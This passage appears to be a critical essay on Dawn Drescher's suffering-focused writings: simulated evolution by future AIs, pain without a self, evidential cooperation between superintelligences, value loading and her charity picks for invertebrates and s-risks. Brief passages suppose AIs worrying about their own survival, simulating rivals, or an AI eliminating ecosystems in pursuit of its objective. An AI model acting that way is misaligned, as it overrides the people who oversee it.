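| Without rounding the neuron-seconds | 18.5 days | 51,000 years |
| Room-temperature computers, 10²⁶ watts | 1.5 years | 1.5 million years |
| Molecular detail, 10⁴² FLOP per second | 32 million years | 32 trillion years |

The sun will last about another five billion years, so the third row is still feasible. With molecular detail, the swarm could finish only about 160 runs.

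A more serious problem for the estimate is that the AI may not need the animals. It could simulate a few thousand people and their ancestors in detail and fill in everything else with background creatures that take little computation and feel nothing. Drescher concedes this and puts the low end of her range at about today's biosphere or less. The motive she finds strongest, predicting other AIs' values, also needs the least detail. Her high figure requires an AI that aims to study evolution itself, for instance how cooperation arises among simple animals.

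### Pain without a self

Most of the animals in the high case would be nematodes and small arthropods. In her fourth post, Drescher proposed a model of what their pain might be like, which separates nociception, pain and suffering, though these usually occur together in people. Nociception is the nerve signal that a harmful stimulus sets off, and she considers it neutral. Pain is a primitive interpretation of that signal as bad. Suffering arises when a creature with a sense of self is concerned about pain because the pain is its own, and it grows as thoughts about the self and the suffering reinforce each other.

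Drescher illustrates the feedback with two people who learn that someone thinks they are stupid. One goes through 23 thoughts, from old embarrassments to homelessness and suicide, while the other has only the first. She bases the model on accounts from people with very little sense of self, including M. E. Thomas, a writer with a diagnosis of psychopathy, and Daniel Ingram, who writes about advanced meditation. She says people in such states notice pain and move on.

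A nematode can learn to avoid a harmless chemical after encountering it alongside something noxious. Drescher infers from this that it probably has pain, but she doubts that it has a self. Bees and ants, which learn roles in a colony, may have something closer to a self.

We can't tell from the model how bad a nematode's pain is. Drescher doesn't know how much worse a self makes pain, and she suggests that simple minds may need stronger pain to learn. One commenter pointed out that a headache or a stubbed toe can be awful without any self-reflection. People with little sense of self still have some 86 billion neurons, so their accounts show at most that pain can exist without a self, not that a nematode's 302 neurons are enough for it.

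This uncertainty affects the simulation estimate, which counts every second of every animal's life equally. Drescher's headcounts and probabilities imply that the expected share of sentient animals is about 8%. That reduction barely matters for a number as large as 500 trillion years. But her 7% for nematodes is the chance that nematodes in general are sentient, so most likely none of the simulated ones feel anything.

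### Could today's AI systems suffer?

Drescher also applies the model to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get higher ones. She considers these programs comparable to nematodes because they learn from negative rewards and generally have no self. She suspects that their worst experiences would include impossible coding tasks, boredom and conflicts between the values they are trained on.

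But rewards have no natural zero. In a task of fixed length, a programmer can add ten points to every reward so that none is negative, without changing which behaviour is best. It would be strange if this turned pain into pleasure. In language model training, the score also often comes after the model has finished its answer, and the training program then uses it to adjust the model. A coding agent stuck on an impossible task may therefore get no negative signal while it is stuck.

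The mainstream academic view is that today's AI systems probably lack welfare, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for them in a morally significant way. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, or only some kind of agency. Future systems may be different. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argued in 2023 that serious candidates for consciousness might exist within a decade.

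Drescher expects digital suffering to outweigh biological suffering once a swarm exists, even if only a tiny fraction of its computing goes to minds that can suffer. Checking this would require a way to compare an AI's suffering with a worm's. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) consider comparisons between biological and artificial beings difficult but potentially tractable.

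### Cooperation without contact

Drescher hopes that AIs will have reasons to prevent suffering even if the first one doesn't care about it. Her argument depends on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Self-Similarity Experiment* (Drescher, 2020) illustrates the idea with two groups of donors who hardly talk to each other. Each has its own favourite causes, but both most want one particular charity to be funded. If each group leaves that charity to the other, the charity runs short of money. But if the two groups reason alike, each can take its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, so a group that covers half the funding gap can expect the other to cover the rest.

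In the 2026 version, the donors are superintelligences that follow updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a single policy covering every situation it could face and sticks to it once it learns which situation it is in. Drescher thinks such an agent would treat similar agents elsewhere as trading partners, which arguably commits it to ECL.

Whether AIs will reason this way may depend on their training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with a language model called Kimi. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of the agent, so the two will probably make the same choice. After reinforcement learning, Kimi called cooperation irrational in 18 of 20 answers, compared with none before. It had moved towards causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes and ignores what it reveals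 about similar agents. An AI that consistently followed that theory would expect to gain nothing from ECL with strangers it can't affect. The change was fragile, though. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi still answered no every time.

The agents also have to be sufficiently alike. In 2020, Drescher looked at 144 positions from Othello games she had played in 2015 and chose the same move as before in 57% of them. That is well above chance, since there were nine legal moves on average, but few people have ever been as similar to her as her younger self. She cautioned that decisions relevant to ECL take months or years, so quick moves in a board game may be weak evidence about them.

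*Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)*, which uses an older name for ECL, criticizes the lack of a sensible measure of similarity. Even a perfect match can be misleading. Someone who always cooperates perfectly matches a program that cooperates unconditionally, but that program would also cooperate with a defector.

In a large enough universe, an agent needs only some partners that resemble it. Drescher thinks the universe may well be infinite, which would provide plenty of them. But it is unclear how to add up value in an infinite universe, which is a problem for ECL if it depends on the universe being infinite, as it may.

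### What the AIs might agree on

If the AIs do cooperate, each will promote a compromise, the set of goals they would all agree on if they could meet and bargain. Drescher expects widely shared values to count for more in this compromise, and a simple example supports her. Suppose 1,000 AIs own one galaxy each. An AI gains 10 points for every galaxy devoted to its private project and 1 point for every galaxy devoted to preventing suffering. Each gets 10 points if they all pursue their own projects but 1,000 if they all prevent suffering, so even a weak concern can win if every AI has it.

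Drescher argues that almost all agents trained by reinforcement learning avoid their own suffering, but an AI can do that while running a trillion simulations of suffering animals. Aversion to the suffering of others is rarer, and she connects it with species whose members help care for one another's young, such as humans, elephants and meerkats. AIs trained on human writing might inherit it. Yet she writes that people know all 8 billion humans can suffer but care about only 10 to 100 of them, and if AIs inherit such limited empathy, it will do little for simulated nematodes.

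She also expects pressure towards simple values, because AIs gain more from cooperating when they can predict each other, and an AI with simple goals is easier to predict. Antifrustrationism, the ethic closest to her own, is simple enough to state as a rule against creating new suffering. It also fits the common intuition that killing is wrong but having no children is fine. An AI that adopted it could still compete for resources, because it would have reason to claim solar systems before life evolved there or another AI filled them with suffering minds. Drescher therefore calls antifrustrationism a candidate Schelling point, though not the only possible one.

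The goal "create as much happiness as possible" is just as short. One commenter on the series objected that people agree that making someone happy is good as widely as they agree that suffering is bad. In the galaxy example, a shared liking for happiness would gain weight in the same way. Drescher told another commenter that she had given up classical utilitarianism around 2013 or 2014 because it clashed with so many people's values, and had since looked for the smallest common denominator. Looking for one may be a good way to write for a wide audience, but AIs that bargain would have no reason to leave out other things they all value.

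In *acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead expects distant civilisations to agree on respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before visiting someone's planet. He also argues that most species exist because they want to, so they won't agree on rules against their own existence. This is also a problem for antifrustrationism, because the civilisations that build AIs all descend from creatures that had offspring, and many of them probably see value in new lives.

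Drescher admits that the result depends on which AIs take part, what each could get on its own and which bargaining solution they use. She calls the underlying theory "under-researched and probably unsolved". In the galaxy example, the usual solutions give the same result only because the AIs are identical. When AIs have different goals, the solutions can produce different compromises, as they did with the 100 units of computing power. AIs that never meet would have to guess which solution the others use, and a wrong guess could lose them the benefits of cooperation. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains, even a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate.

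### Why human choices would count

If AIs did converge on antifrustrationism, they would have less reason to simulate evolution. Each could infer the others' core values from history and would know that its partners object to such simulations. This argument is somewhat circular, because an AI has to assume that the others share the value to skip the simulation that would test whether they do. Critch argues independently that AIs can do without simulations because they can reach agreement with fewer resources by writing arguments or proofs about each other. A commenter replied that this works only between agents whose decisions are already linked, and that simulation could bring in other agents.

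In Drescher's argument, an AI knows little about other civilisations beyond what it can infer from its own. If people train their AIs to care about suffering, an AI can take this as evidence that similar civilisations do the same. Drescher says the whole process depends on humanity providing that evidence.

An AI that knows nothing about other civilisations can learn quite a lot from its own case. Suppose it starts out considering every possible share of suffering-averse civilisations equally likely. It should then expect two thirds of the others to have given their AIs an aversion to suffering if its own makers did so, and one third if they didn't. But an AI that already knew a lot about how civilisations develop would change its estimate much less.

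Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. Drescher also wants developers to prepare AIs for these norms by training them to value cooperation for its own sake. She thinks corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown, could help too. A corrigible AI might worry less about its own survival, so it would have less need to simulate possible rivals and could compromise more readily. But she also expects a less risk-averse AI to race harder for resources.

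### From neutral tools to chosen values

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, Drescher preferred value-neutral tools such as escrow to alignment. She thought alignment would make enemies of most possible agents, and her argument did not use ECL. In 2026 she called value loading, or getting chosen values into AI systems, the highest-leverage intervention in her series and thought it might matter more than all the others combined.

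She doesn't explain the shift, but her ECL argument partly reconciles the two positions. If most AIs dislike suffering, an AI that shares this dislike should come into conflict with few others. Unlike escrow, value loading could also protect minds that suffer while the AIs are at peace.

Drescher proposes the objective to "minimize total suffering, weighted by probability of sentience and intensity". Like nearly aligned AIs, an AI with that goal would be an ideal target for extortion, since anyone could threaten to create suffering. She says that the right values would solve most of the problems in her series, "game theoretic risks notwithstanding". She asks for value loading that is sophisticated about game theory but does not work out how to achieve it.

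The objective also leaves out the principles that keep Drescher from acting directly on her own axiology. She accepts that an AI with this objective might choose to have no ecosystems. Unless developers added such principles, only whatever cooperation they had managed to train into the AI would restrain it.

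## How the values shaped what Drescher funds and recommends

Two of the causes Drescher has funded, invertebrate welfare and s-risks from AI, follow directly from her ethics. She donated to both during a few years of earning to give, which means working in an ordinary job in order to donate much of the pay. One recipient was Rethink Priorities' research on invertebrates. She has thought about small invertebrates since Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering, warned over ten years ago against walking on grass.

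The two charities she ran earlier are weaker evidence, because they funded international development as well as animal rights. By 2026, Drescher had been involved in charity for 16 years but in animal rights for only 11, and she probably did some of her charity work before she gave up classical utilitarianism.

Her reasons for earning to give had little to do with suffering. In a May 2026 entry in *Dawn Drescher’s Quick takes*, she wrote that she had almost never applied for jobs in effective altruism because she was afraid of displacing a better candidate. She also thought that mistakes in allocating funds could harm billions or trillions of beings. Her donations from a company salary, by contrast, were money that charities would not otherwise have had. She planned to move into grantmaking when funding in the movement was about to grow, and to return to earning when it shrank.

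She has since become less worried about applying. Friends who hire for charities told her that some applicants lie about their qualifications, so if she doesn't apply, a job might go to someone worse. She is now looking for grantmaking roles in AI safety, in work on AI and animals, and in the infrastructure that grantmakers use.

### GiveWiki and the top picks of 2023

In 2023, Drescher called s-risks from AI the top priority of our time. That year she was also running GiveWiki, a crowdsourced charity evaluator she had co-founded. It ranked AI safety projects by how much support they had from donors with good track records.

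Drescher (2023) described the scoring in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*. Each evaluator divided 1,000 credits among projects in proportion to the impact they thought the projects had already had. Donors earned a score by giving early and generously to projects that did well. A project's support score depended on how much high-scoring donors had given it, and how early.

GiveWiki based a donor's influence on rank, so the top donor counted only slightly more than the second. If one donor had more than 90% of the influence over a project's score, GiveWiki ignored that donor until others registered donations to the project.

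Drescher gave practical reasons for limiting GiveWiki to AI safety. The narrower scope gave her a smaller, more clearly defined audience, and she could recruit evaluators from her own network. She also knew people in animal rights, but that field already had Animal Charity Evaluators, so GiveWiki would have added little there. She hoped to find people to run versions for other causes.

The GiveWiki's results differed from what her own ranking of causes would have produced. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* (Drescher, 2023) listed the top three projects in December as FAR AI (which works on making AI systems trustworthy), the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center, none of which was an s-risk group. In the longer November list, two of the 18 projects with support scores above 200 were s-risk groups, the Center for Reducing Suffering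 and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The gap is clearer in the evaluators' credits, where the Center for Reducing Suffering came 14th of 21 projects, with 397 of about 10,900 credits, or less than 4%. If Drescher had filled in the form alone and applied her factor of 10¹² for s-risk work over other work on existential risks, the group would have received practically all of her credits, provided she thought its work was any good. She may have been one of the evaluators, but most of them were other people. One of them worried that talking about s-risks in public could easily do more harm than good if done badly.

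Large AI safety funders also had a lot of influence. The three top-ranked donors were the investor Jaan Tallinn, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund, whose public grants Drescher had imported. She warned that the top three picks mostly reflected what was popular with grantmakers in effective altruism.

For donors who wanted something more "unorthodox", she suggested both s-risk groups and a policy organisation called Pour Demain. All three scored 209, against 212–213 for the top three. She may have chosen them because they were next on the list rather than because of her values, since in November they had come directly after the nine groups in the top tiers.

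She considered such small differences in score uninformative, so a donor worried about s-risks could choose either group without going against the ranking. More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 between them, wanted to follow GiveWiki's recommendations. Most of that money would probably have gone elsewhere if they had started at the top of the ranking.

A LessWrong reader regretted that people rarely compared AI safety research with reducing suffering in the near term. Drescher agreed, and said that animal rights might well win "even more clearly" on the parameters she had been using. This is compatible with her post on s-risks, because most GiveWiki projects worked on other parts of AI safety. But it means she was running an evaluator for a field that, by her own reckoning, might not have been the best place for a marginal donation. The practical reasons may justify this, since a good evaluator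 in one field can achieve more than a redundant one in a better field.

### Where she would put money for wild invertebrates

In the third post of her welfare biology series (May 2026), Drescher worked out what someone who shares her quiz answers should fund. She took many of the candidates from a new Rethink Priorities database of 28 short reports. She sorted the candidates mostly by two rules.

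The first rule is that preventing births is better than making deaths less painful. A less painful insecticide spares an insect perhaps a few hours of agony, while preventing its birth avoids everything bad in its life. The second rule is not to bring new sentient beings into existence to spare others.

Beef shows why she needs the second rule. Farming displaces soil animals, and a kilogram of beef displaces about 26 times as many animal-years of soil life as a kilogram of chicken and 395 times as many as soy milk. Someone who only wanted to minimise the number of soil animals would therefore eat a lot of beef. Drescher objects that this creates cattle, with all the frustrations of their lives, to prevent invertebrates from existing. She recommends eating cheap plant-based food and donating the savings.

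She ranks research first. Nobody knows whether a nematode's reaction to harm involves any feeling, or whether changes in land use permanently reduce soil animal populations. She thinks a few hundred thousand dollars of research could redirect tens or hundreds of millions. She also wants researchers to compare how painfully different insecticides kill. Pyrethroids cause hours of paralytic seizures, while Bt, a bacterial insecticide, kills by sepsis over several days. This comparison would be useful whether insects' lives are good or bad overall, so the recommendation depends less on her ethics than the others.

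Her second choice is the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates programmes that save lives in poor countries, and a health policy fund run by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research. Saving lives means there are more people to feed, which takes more cropland. According to the researcher Vasco Grilo, a dollar to GiveWell's top charities adds about 137 square metres of cropland for a year. Drescher estimates that farmland has between an eighth and half as many soil animals as the natural land it replaces. She thinks the benefit to people justifies the donation anyway.

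This recommendation doesn't fit easily with her second rule, because the soil animals disappear only if there are more people to feed. She could reply that the charities save people for their own sake, whereas the cattle in her example exist to displace something else. The effect on population is also uncertain. She cites David Roodman, who doubts it because parents may have fewer children when fewer children die.

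The third group of measures targets particular species, above all the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat mammals alive. An infested wild animal that goes untreated nearly always dies within about 14 days, and an estimated 10–30% of that time is excruciating. Governments kept the fly out of North and Central America by releasing sterile males, until the barrier in Panama collapsed in 2024. The United States is now raising production towards 300 million sterile flies a week. Eliminating the species across South America would also end this breeding programme. Drescher calls it the strongest entry in the database.

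But much of its appeal comes from the benefit to mammals. Many of them would live to die of something else, so part of that benefit is a less painful death, which ranks below preventing births under her first rule. The births it prevents are of flies, whose capacity for welfare is 0.013 in the estimates she uses, compared with about 0.5 for a mammal. The case for it therefore depends at least as much on how terrible the pain is as on antifrustrationism.

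Drescher's view on malaria mosquitoes shows more clearly what her values add. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, could save people either by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria or by eliminating them. The Rethink Priorities report leans towards keeping the mosquitoes because of ethical concerns about extinction. Drescher prefers elimination because trillions of mosquitoes would otherwise be born and die every year.

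Because of her values, Drescher also disagrees with many conservationists. She advises against campaigning to stop biofuel mandates, wind turbines or neonicotinoid coatings on seeds. Turbines kill insects almost instantly, and she expects most of those insects would otherwise have died of parasites, infections or starvation. She also opposes stabilising ecosystems that go through booms and busts, because they usually support more animals when stable.

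### Broad measures and their weak point

Drescher prefers measures that reduce nematodes and arthropods together, because they work whichever group turns out to matter more and avoid side effects such as a surge in nematodes after the mites that eat them are gone. Laws and subsidies also already exist for land use, so nobody has to start a new policy from scratch.

But she later added a warning to the post that Grilo had found a study in which different habitats had surprisingly similar numbers of nematodes. If that is right, converting land to crops may barely affect the number of nematodes, the largest group of soil animals.

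Grilo had already corrected her on another point, in the comments on the quiz. Drescher had cited his estimate that GiveWell's top charities affect soil animals about 90,000 times as much as they affect people. That figure did come from one of his articles, but his preferred estimate was now 41.5. He assumed that an animal's welfare is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power, and he considered any power from 0 to 2 reasonable:

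| Power | One nematode's welfare, if a human's is 1 | Effect on soil animals, if the effect on humans is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.9 billion |
| 1 | about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 41.5 |
| 2 | about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0000108 |

At the bottom of this range, the benefit to people is about 93,000 times the effect on soil animals, almost the reverse of the figure Drescher had cited. The range covers only the uncertainty about how much each animal's welfare counts, not doubts about population growth, land use or nematode numbers.

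The older estimates gave a nematode about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ of a human's capacity for welfare, a figure Drescher calls a placeholder. Grilo's preferred power of 1 makes that figure about 1,900 times smaller. The overall estimate fell by a factor of about 2,200, so the lower weight per nematode seems to explain most of the change. Nematodes still account for most of the 41.5, so most of that effect disappears if their numbers are the same in fields and forests.

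Drescher agreed to stop citing the precise number and to clarify Grilo's views. But her third post still relies on other estimates that Grilo made with the higher weight. Grilo recommends research on soil invertebrates and on comparing welfare across species, rather than pursuing whichever changes in land use look most cost-effective for soil animals. His position supports Drescher's first choice and counts against using soil animals as an argument for her second.

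Another commenter found the third post unsettling because it seemed to assume that soil animals have bad lives, and asked whether aliens who saw human suffering should shrink our food supply so that fewer of us were born. Drescher replied that the aliens could ask us what we want, but she has to guess what nematodes want, like the mother of a baby who can't talk yet. Her guess draws on her intuitions about people. She would not want humans to have as many children as possible with lives barely worth living, and she applies the same standard to species with thousands of offspring.

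Her reply doesn't answer the question about the aliens completely, since humans who are not yet born can't be consulted either.

### Her advice in 2026

Drescher ends the series with four recommendations. She advises readers to support research on s-risks from AI, for which she names the Center on Long-Term Risk, and to argue for considering invertebrates in AI governance, the laws and policies that steer AI. She also advises them to keep funding near-term work as a hedge in case superintelligence never comes or nobody can influence it, and to take digital suffering seriously, because if we can't tell whether today's systems suffer, we will be helpless when there are vastly more of them.

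Only the first depends strongly on giving suffering extra weight. Concern for invertebrates and digital minds depends more on which beings one thinks are sentient. A classical utilitarian who thought nematodes were sentient would also want them represented in AI policy, though perhaps with the aim of increasing their number. Hedging makes sense on almost any values, but hedging by preventing births makes sense only on some.

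In her profile, Drescher professes "unbearable pity for the suffering of all sentient beings" and then lists three missions that do not mention suffering. She wants to increase the "surface area" of AI safety, which presumably means widening the range of people and ideas in the field. She also wants to support ideas for better coordination between countries and between AIs during a multipolar takeoff, and to put AI safety funders and other decision-makers in a better strategic position during that time. She hopes to do this by helping new projects start, making research grants and paying for work after it has succeeded.

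Any AI safety funder could share the first and third missions. The second is closest to her 2023 argument about conflict between AIs, but a funder who cared only about human survival would also have good reason to fund much of the same work, because a war between AIs could kill everyone.
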